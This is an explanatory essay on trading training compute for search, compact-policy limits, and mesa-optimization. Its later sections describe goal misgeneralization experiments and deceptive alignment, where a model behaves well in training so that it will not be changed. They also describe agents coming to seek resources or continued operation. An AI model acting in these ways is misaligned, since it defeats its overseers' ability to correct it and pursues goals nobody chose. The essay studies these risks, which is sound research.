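*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), which studies AlphaZero-style training on Connect Four and Pentago, leaves network updates out of its compute totals because they take so much less compute than the search. Braun's run took an estimated 100 billion simulations and used 836.6 million training examples, counting repeats. Training used each new position about four times, so generating each one took roughly 480 simulations.

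Braun tried to reduce the computation that search takes during training by having a network predict which positions needed less of it. For about the same average amount of search, the predicted allocation brought the move preferences closer to those of a deep search, but the resulting players were roughly 60 to 100 rating points weaker than players trained the ordinary way. Braun suggests this happened because the easy positions, which received little search, mostly reinforced predictions the network already made. If so, the most useful searches are those whose results differ from the network's predictions, and the computation they need is hard to reduce.

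### Learning with no search at all

Training doesn't require tree search. R2D2 learned Atari games without it and came close to MuZero's median score. Such agents compare alternatives across many episodes instead of within a tree.

If one opening move wins 50% of its games and another wins 52%, a player has to try each about 5,000 times for the difference to reach twice its standard error. REINFORCE, a simple policy-learning method, does something similar in every state at once. It makes an action more likely after a game that goes well and less likely after one that goes badly. Over thousands of games, the luck averages out and the better move gains probability. A network reduces the number of games needed by combining evidence from similar positions.

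Q-learning also optimizes during training, even if the agent never uses search. Every backup compares the next actions one step ahead and takes the maximum of their estimated values. The final greedy choice relies on all of these comparisons.

In Hex, Anthony and colleagues compared REINFORCE with expert iteration, which trains a network to imitate a search. They started both methods from the same network and measured progress against the number of network evaluations. Over five runs, expert iteration learned stronger policies faster on average and varied less between runs. They attribute this to the search, which explored several replies to each move and so kept the network from specializing against its current opponent. The comparison covers only one small game with exact rules, and trial and error may be the only option where nobody has a good model.

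### Exchanging training for search

The best way to divide computation between training and play depends on how much of one can replace the other. Jones (2021) measured this tradeoff for Hex in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, training about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 with 64 nodes of search per move. The 9×9 networks then played with between 1 and 512 nodes per move.

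For each tenfold increase in training computation, a player could reach the same strength with about a fifteenth of the computation during play. If its network stays the same size, a player that needs 225 nodes per move would need 15 after ten times as much training and 1 after a hundred times as much. The reduction stops there because a player must evaluate at least one node per move.

Suppose the original training takes 1 unit of compute and choosing all the moves the player will ever make takes P units. At this rate, ten times as much training changes the total from 1 + P to 10 + P/15, which is lower when P is above about 9.6. If the rate held at every scale, total compute would be lowest when training used about 1.2 times as much as all later play. A player built for one tournament should therefore rely on search, and one that millions of people will use should get most of its strength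 from training.

Jones had expected play to need much less computation than training and was surprised that one could so easily substitute for the other. Jones's explanation is that a search optimizes for only one position, while training has to optimize for all of them. The toy model of Hubinger and colleagues leads to the same conclusion for unrelated situations, but Hex positions are evidently related, because more training reduces the search needed in all of them.

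In a five-year-old experiment on a small game, a network learned to play 9×9 Hex nearly perfectly in less than three hours on a single gaming graphics card. But each time the board grew by one row and one column, the training computation needed for perfect play increased about sevenfold. If that trend continued to 19×19, the size of a Go board, training would take about 280 million times as much computation, and three hours would become nearly 100,000 years.

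The same choice arises with language models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) contrasts training-time scaling, which increases a model's size and data, with test-time scaling, which uses more computation on each answer, for example by drawing several samples, reasoning for longer, searching over partial solutions or checking the result. Suppose training takes 100 million units of computation and one answer takes 1. Drawing ten answers to each question and keeping the best adds 9 units per question, so after about 11 million questions the extra sampling has used as much computation as training did.

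That calculation measures the resources the samples use, but not how much they improve performance. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that scaling laws are regularities measured within one controlled family of experiments. Jones's factor of 15 therefore can't be applied to language models, where the trade-off would have to be measured separately and could differ between, say, mathematics and translation.

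### Ginsberg's counting argument

A trained network also takes up memory, but it can take less than a table of its training labels. With 128 possible values, each ChessBench label takes 7 bits, so a table of all 15.3 billion would fill about 13 gigabytes, even without recording which position each label belongs to. The network's 270 million parameters take about 1.1 gigabytes at 32 bits each. The network is less exact than the table, but it can evaluate positions the table lacks.

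Researchers argued in the 1980s about how far such compression can go. In 1987 Marcel Schoppers proposed *universal plans*, which specify an action for every situation a robot might meet, so that it never has to stop and replan. His example was a robot stacking blocks while a baby wanders about and knocks them over.

Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning* (1989), replied that such plans are usually too large to store. He considered a robot with n yes-or-no sensors and a separate on-off signal for each of a actions. The sensors distinguish 2ⁿ situations, so there are

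(2ᵃ)^(2ⁿ) possible plans.

Now suppose the robot stores its plan as a circuit of g logic gates, each with two inputs. A gate can be one of 16 types, and each input can come from any gate or sensor, so there are

at most 16ᵍ × (g + n)^(2g + a) circuits.

Unless the number of gates g is enormous, far fewer circuits than plans exist, so most plans have no circuit of that size. A typical plan needs about 31,000 gates with 20 sensors and one action, and about 15 billion with 40 sensors. Ginsberg argued that allowing small deviations from the plan doesn't help much, because even deciding whether to act at all requires a circuit whose size grows exponentially with the number of sensors.

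The argument is about all possible plans, nearly all of which are arbitrary lists with no pattern, and it depends on every combination of sensor readings being possible. Useful policies usually have a great deal of structure. Schoppers (1994), in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*, calculated that a world with N blocks has about Nᴺ states, but that universal plans for it grow only as N³. For 20 blocks, that is on the order of 8,000 plan elements for about 10²⁶ states. The plans stay small because they use variables, so one rule such as "if something is on top of the block you need, move it" covers every pair of blocks.

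Ginsberg's test case was a robot that has to arrange nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", a problem with more than 362,880 possible arrangements. David Chapman answered in *Penguins Can Make Cake* with Blockhead, a program that solved the problem efficiently. Nils Nilsson had also found a solution, but Ginsberg objected that it relied on new sensors designed for the task, including one that reported which block to move first. Such a sensor does part of the planning, much like the KataGo input feature that marks stones a ladder could capture.

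Ginsberg also doubted that a compact plan could play chess, because moving one piece by a square can change the best move. The chess networks that play without search show that a compact policy can play very well, but not perfectly, and they tend to fail in the kind of position he described. He did accept approximate plans for fast tasks such as video games, where MuZero later gained almost nothing from searching at decision time.

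### Small, fast and always right

A counting argument can't show that any particular task needs a large policy, but later results do this for specific families of tasks, using assumptions from the theory of computation. In *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, Jonsson and Bäckström asked whether a small, fast policy can reach the goal whenever the goal is reachable. They required the policy's size and running time to be at most polynomial in the length of the task's description.

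Their proof uses a well-known logic puzzle. A formula contains n variables, each true or false, and a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C". The question is whether any choice of values makes every clause true, and nobody knows a method that answers this quickly for all formulas. The proof turns the puzzle into a planning task:

1. The agent can set each variable to true or false, once.
2. It can tick off a clause when one of the clause's three parts is true.
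3. The starting state lists the clauses of the formula as unticked and all other clauses as already ticked.
4. The goal is to have every clause ticked, which is possible only if the formula has a solution, and then takes at most 8n³ + 2n actions.

The rules and the goal are the same for every formula with n variables, since the formula appears only in the starting state. A single small, fast policy that always reached the goal would therefore solve all of these formulas quickly. That would merge the upper levels of the *polynomial hierarchy*, a sequence of increasingly hard classes of problems that most computer scientists believe to be distinct. If they are right, no such policy exists, so no amount of training can find one.

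Jonsson and Bäckström also report an earlier result by Bart Selman that, under a similar assumption, some block-stacking goals have no small, fast policy that always uses the fewest moves.

A policy that is always right is easy to write if it only has to be fast or only has to be small. Complete precomputation stores the best action for every state in a table. The table is fast to use, because the agent can look up its state by checking one fact at a time, but its size grows exponentially with the number of facts. Decision-time search plans afresh at every step and carries out only the first action. The program is small, but it may take exponentially long. In general, a policy that is always right can't be both small and fast.

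The replanning program has to look for shortest plans. Jonsson and Bäckström describe a task with two switches, p and q, in which the goal is to turn p on. If the planner always flips q before turning p on, an agent that takes only the first step of each new plan flips q forever.

*On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* (Liberatore, 2011) extended the limit to tasks with chance and rewards. In its example, the environment generates a random formula and the agent declares it solvable or unsolvable. The environment then assigns a random value to each of the n variables. Declaring "unsolvable" always gives a reward of 2. Declaring "solvable" gives 2ⁿ⁺¹ if the random values solve the formula and 1 if they don't. If exactly one of the 2ⁿ possible assignments solves the formula, "solvable" gives almost 3 on average, and if none does, it gives 1.

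The action gap in this task is always about 1 or more, so an agent could tolerate large errors in its values, but the values are still hard to compute. Unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, no small, fast policy makes the right declaration in every state. No small, fast function computes the exact values either, because an agent could use it to choose correctly by comparing the values of the two declarations.

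### What this means for a network

*Algorithms and Limits for Compact Plan Representations* summarizes the known limit that reactive plans can't in general be compact, efficient and correct at once. A network gives up being correct in every state, and the limit doesn't apply to a policy that is compact, efficient and usually correct.

Liberatore's task shows how large that difference can be. With three variables, the environment draws 216 random clauses. Each assignment of values to the variables satisfies all the clauses with probability (7/8)²¹⁶, and there are only eight assignments, so fewer than one formula in 400 billion has a solution. An agent that always answers "unsolvable" will almost never be wrong, and its policy can be written in one line. With more variables, solvable formulas become even rarer.

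The one-line policy still fails on some formulas, and an opponent who could write the formula would choose one of them. The adversaries that beat KataGo did the same in Go, by steering games into ring positions that self-play had rarely produced. A compact network would also do badly without an opponent if the task's ordinary states were hard. The theorems show that a few constructed tasks have hard states, but not how common such states are in chess, robotics or other tasks people want to automate.

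The theorems also concern tasks that grow ever larger. Chess has a fixed board size, so they don't rule out a network that plays it perfectly, though such a network might need more parameters than anyone can build.

### When paying in advance is worthwhile

The choice between a learned policy and search depends on response time as well as total computation. A robot controller that acts a hundred times a second has 10 milliseconds for each decision, so a search that takes 1.5 seconds would take up the time for 150 decisions. The learned policy is the better choice there, even if the robot never makes enough decisions to save as much computation as training used. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move, a fast answer has almost no value.

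The training also has to stay useful for long enough to save more computation than it uses. If the reward changes every week and the network can't take the new reward as an input, each week's decisions have to save enough search to make up for retraining. Successor features and goal-conditioned values let one round of training serve many goals, but not a changed environment.

Ginsberg's closing concession is a good guide to which states are worth covering. He did not dispute that an agent can plan ahead for all reasonably likely situations, or even "all the vaguely likely ones", but he expected it either to replan for the rest or to accept permanent limits on its ability.

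Nilsson proposed combining a stored policy with search by making "plan" one of the actions the policy can choose. The agent would act at once in familiar states and search in the others, which saves most of the computation if unfamiliar states are rare. But the policy has to recognize unfamiliar states, and Ginsberg pointed out that the only effective way is to label them explicitly in advance. A network's confidence is a poor substitute for these labels. KataGo, for example, was confident of winning in positions with ring-shaped groups of stones, but went on to lose those games.

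## What the substitution means for mesa-optimization

The chess networks that researchers have examined search less internally than Hubinger and colleagues expected in 2019. But their argument mattered because a trained system might competently pursue a goal that nobody chose, and a system that acts on a learned value function can do that too.

### Direct and amortised optimization

Millidge's essay on amortised optimization sorts systems by when they optimize. A *direct optimizer* works out its answer after it meets the situation. In state s, it computes

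action = argmaxₐ score(s,a)

An amortised optimizer did its optimizing earlier, on a dataset of situations and good answers. Training looked for parameters φ that make a function f reproduce those answers:

φ = the parameters that minimize the average error of f(s; φ)

An amortised system only evaluates a learned function when it acts. Policy networks and Q-learning are amortised, while tree search is the standard example of direct optimization. Millidge counted almost all machine learning at the time as amortised.

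With unlimited computing power, a direct optimizer finds the best action, even one nobody has seen before, while an amortised optimizer finds the best fit to its data. For example, a network trained on the games of club players would become a perfect model of club play. Millidge therefore expected amortised systems to stay close to their training behaviour and saw misgeneralization as the main danger. Millidge also suspected, without much confidence, that a network with a fixed number of layers has little room for a powerful internal search. A language model that reads back its own text has more room because it can spread a search over many passes.

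Readers of the essay disputed several of these points. One replied that nobody knows what architecture direct optimization requires, and that feed-forward networks can compute a very wide range of functions. Later evidence of look-ahead in a fifteen-layer chess network partly supports this reply. Another argued that language models imitate goal-seeking people so well that they must do something close to search. A third answered that training at that scale could produce heuristics that look goal-directed without any search.

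A more damaging reply is that staying close to the training data is only reassuring if the data are harmless. Engineers with more computing power often use it to generate more data. If a search produces the data, the data will also contain the strange solutions that a direct optimizer would find, and the network learns to copy them. Checking the data for such solutions could be as hard as checking the search. AlphaZero and similar programs are trained on data from their own searches.

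Other readers pointed out that the two kinds of optimization mix easily. Suppose a network scores a language model's answers. An engineer can draw a hundred answers to each question and keep the highest-scoring one, or train the model until its first answer scores well. The objective is the same either way. *MAVIS* (2025) describes a method in between, which uses a learned value model for each objective to influence the language model's choice of every token (a word or piece of a word). The user can change the balance between objectives without retraining. Millidge also expected advanced AI to be a hybrid, but mostly amortised.

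### Testing the 2019 definition

The 2019 definition requires a mesa-optimizer to search internally, guided by its own objective. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook, contrasts such a model with one that memorizes a good output for each situation. The chess networks, which use learned values, fit neither description because they do little planning but play well in positions they have never seen.

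A policy network gives each move a probability, and the program plays the most probable one. Picking the highest score is a search only in a very loose sense. An image classifier also picks the most probable label, and Hubinger and colleagues don't generally count image classifiers as optimizers. A policy network could still run a search internally, but we couldn't tell from its moves alone.

A greedy chooser over action values fits the wording of the definition better. In chess it has about 30 candidate moves, a score for each, and a comparison that picks the highest. But a programmer wrote the comparison, and training supplied only the scores. The comparison also contributes little to the choice of a good move, since picking one of 30 moves takes at most about 5 bits of optimization. Nearly everything else that makes the move good is already in the scores.

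It is less clear whether those scores count as an objective. A value predicts how much reward will follow, and an agent that treats this prediction as the reward can perform very badly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) illustrates this with a three-state environment. An agent in a waiting state tries to reach a middle state and succeeds with some small probability, say 1% per step. Each step in the middle state gives a reward of −1. From there the agent can stay or move to a goal state, which gives a reward of 20 and sends it back to waiting. The best policy always moves from the middle state to the goal and collects a total reward of 19 every 102 steps on average.

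Under that policy, the middle state is worth 18.6 more than the waiting state, and the goal is worth 19.8 more. An agent that acts greedily on these values correctly leaves the middle state. A long-horizon optimizer that received the same numbers as rewards would stay there, because staying earns 18.6 per step and going round the cycle earns only about 0.4. Its true reward would then be −1 per step, the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues prove that mixing even a little value into the reward can have this effect when the goal's reward is large enough and the wait is long enough. They also show that a common method of learning rewards from people's choices can cause this mixing, because people choose things for their later benefits. These results concern a very small example, but they show that accurate values can guide one-step choices well and still be a very bad objective for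 a planner.

A program that uses a value network inside a tree search, as AlphaZero does, is an optimizer by any definition. Hubinger and colleagues describe such programs as optimizers that people built on purpose. They note that this design reduces the benefit of a learned search and lets programmers train the objective directly to predict the reward. The learned objective can still be wrong in unfamiliar situations, as it was when KataGo misjudged ring-shaped groups.

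| System | What it compares when it acts | Is the whole program an optimizer? | Is the trained network a mesa-optimizer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy network | Nothing outside the network | Only if the network searches internally | Only if it searches internally |
| Greedy chooser over action values | Single actions, by learned value | By the wording, yes | Only if it searches internally |
| Tree search with a value network | Sequences of actions, by learned value | Yes | Only if it searches internally |

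The last column is the same in every row because a value network can also contain a search. Hubinger and colleagues mention TreeQN, a Q-learning agent designed to use a tree search over imagined states when calculating its action values.

We cannot tell from any of these verdicts what a system will pursue in a new situation. Hubinger and colleagues assumed that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective, but added in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for having one. Experiments have since tested agents with no built-in search.

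### Wrong goals without a planner

In *goal misgeneralization*, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal, even though its training rewards were correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using feed-forward actor-critic networks trained on simple video games. In CoinRun, the agent runs and jumps past enemies to reach a coin, which in training was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end.

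The team then examined the critic, or value network. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference. The critic had learned to value the place where the coin used to be. To see whether the actor shared this goal, the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall. The critic's values were highest just before the wall, so an agent following it would have stopped there. The actor kept running right and went through the wall all 114 times it got that far, so the two networks had learned different wrong goals. Langosco and colleagues conclude that an actor could pursue the wrong goal even if the critic had learned the true values.

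In another game, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, and keys were useful only for opening them. It trained in levels with twice as many chests as keys. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest.

Langosco and colleagues say that their work neither demonstrates nor addresses mesa-optimization, and they did not look for search inside their networks. Their results show that an agent can pursue a wrong goal without a built-in planner, but can't rule out a small learned one. The definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) doesn't depend on whether the agent searches. It requires only that the agent be able to do the intended task and that its behaviour fit some other goal, not that it represent a goal internally.

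An example from Shah and colleagues shows how a short training horizon can cause the problem. An agent earns reward for collecting apples, loses reward when monsters catch it, and can pick up shields for protection. They trained it on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always around. In 200-step episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed, at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

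An agent that pursues the wrong goal can also do worse than one that acts at random. In a three-dimensional world, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the bot and kept collecting penalties, even though it could observe them. An agent acting at random would usually have scored about 0 or 1. Shah and colleagues note that they designed many of their examples to go wrong, so the examples are weak evidence of how often this happens in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the coin agent to explain goal misgeneralization.

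*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) looks at when this happens. Its example is a mouse trained to find cheese that is usually in the corner of a maze. Suppose total rewards run from 0 to 1, the cheese is elsewhere in 0.5% of the training mazes, and training stops once a policy's average total reward is within 0.01 of the best possible. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.005 on average, so training can stop with that policy. If the cheese is almost never in the corner after training, the mouse almost always fails.

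Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead have an adversary choose the training mazes in which the agent falls furthest short of the best policy. A mouse that ignores cheese then keeps getting mazes with the cheese moved. They prove that a policy within a small margin of the best on this training objective is also within that margin on any mixture of the mazes the adversary could choose. In their experiments, existing methods of this type reduced goal misgeneralization but didn't eliminate it. The approach also needs correct rewards in the unusual mazes. For the coin agent, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced failures.

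Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict which goals agents will end up with. They trained maze agents to reach one coloured shape, or one and then another, using more than 100 training sequences. Then they put pairs of objects in new mazes and recorded which one each agent reached first. The agents had never been trained to choose between objects, but a single score per object for each agent was enough to predict the more frequent choice in 89.73% of held-out pairs. Agents trained without a planner can therefore have fairly consistent preferences in situations they never trained on.

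Features of the first object also kept some of their value to the agent after it had trained on a different object. Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more than colour, but an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to reach a yellow line preferred a yellow gem to a red line 89% of the time. These results suggest that intuition is a poor guide to which feature an agent will prefer.

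### What a system can do with a wrong goal

Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that has come to value the number of times it sweeps a dusty floor. In training, this gives clean floors. A robot that plans could work out that scattering the dust would let it sweep again. A robot that acts on learned values would do this only if its network assigned a high value to scattering dust, which is unlikely if the option never came up in training. So a system limited to learned values should be less able to find new ways to pursue a bad goal.

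This protection is incomplete. Training is itself a search for routes, and it can find very strange ones. For example, the program that beat KataGo by building rings developed that strategy over many training games. An agent can also combine stored behaviours in new ways, as the robot choosing between coins and gems did in the back room.

Learned values also make a wrong goal harder to find. A hand-programmed planner has a list of candidate plans, with a predicted result and a score for each. An engineer can read these and change the objective, and the planner will follow the new one at its next decision. A value network outputs only a number for each state. Researchers can learn something by altering the state and watching the number, as Langosco and colleagues did with the coin, but anyone who predicted that agent's behaviour from its critic would have wrongly expected it to stop at the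 wall. Such tests are more informative for an agent that chooses by comparing learned values, because the values determine its actions. Correcting the goal still takes more training, and Brown and Young's results suggest that traces of the old goal may survive.

A search that training produced inside a network would combine both problems. It could find new routes, and its plans and objective would be hidden in the activations, where researchers would have to find them with probes, as they did with the Sokoban agent's routes.

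### Whether internal search is the decisive question

One view is that the long-run outcomes a system trains on matter more than whether it searches. Bellman backups raise the value of any state that tends to lead to reward, so a network trained this way comes to favour useful means, such as keys, without working out what they are for. Hubinger and colleagues make a similar point about evolution. Because evolution made injuries painful, a child avoids stubbing its toe without reasoning that an injury might slightly reduce its chance of having children twenty years later. By the same logic, an agent trained over long periods in which resources or continued operation led to reward could come to seek them without planning. Hubinger and colleagues also warn that penalizing running time, which should discourage learned search, may encourage this kind of proxy goal in any search that does develop.

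The opposing view is that search makes a wrong goal dangerous. Hubinger and colleagues expect a mesa-optimizer to pursue its objective more reliably in new situations, because it computes its behaviour from that objective. They worry most about *deceptive alignment*, in which a model with its own objective understands that it is in training and behaves well so that training won't change it. Such a model has to predict what training would do to it and choose its behaviour accordingly. A stored habit of behaving well isn't deceptive, and a network without search would be unlikely to drop the habit once training could no longer change it, unless training had taught it to.

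The disagreement depends largely on how new the dangerous situations are. If they resemble training, learned values are enough to cause harm, as with the agent that followed the wrong bot. If they require a sequence of actions that training never rewarded, an agent that can search has a clear advantage. The experiments on goal misgeneralization don't test this, because in each one the agent pursued its wrong goal with skills it already had. A direct test would give two agents the same wrong goal, let only one plan, and put both in levels with a harmful shortcut that neither had seen before.

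The deceptive case seems to need something like search, but the more ordinary failures don't. In those, the goal that training instils matters even if the network doesn't search, though search affects how much damage the goal can do. An agent's lack of search may also be temporary. Engineers often add search to a trained network because it improves performance, as it did for the chess programs and the robots with cubes. If someone put the CoinRun critic inside a planner with a good model of the game, the program would look for ways to reach the end wall, including ways the original agent had never tried.
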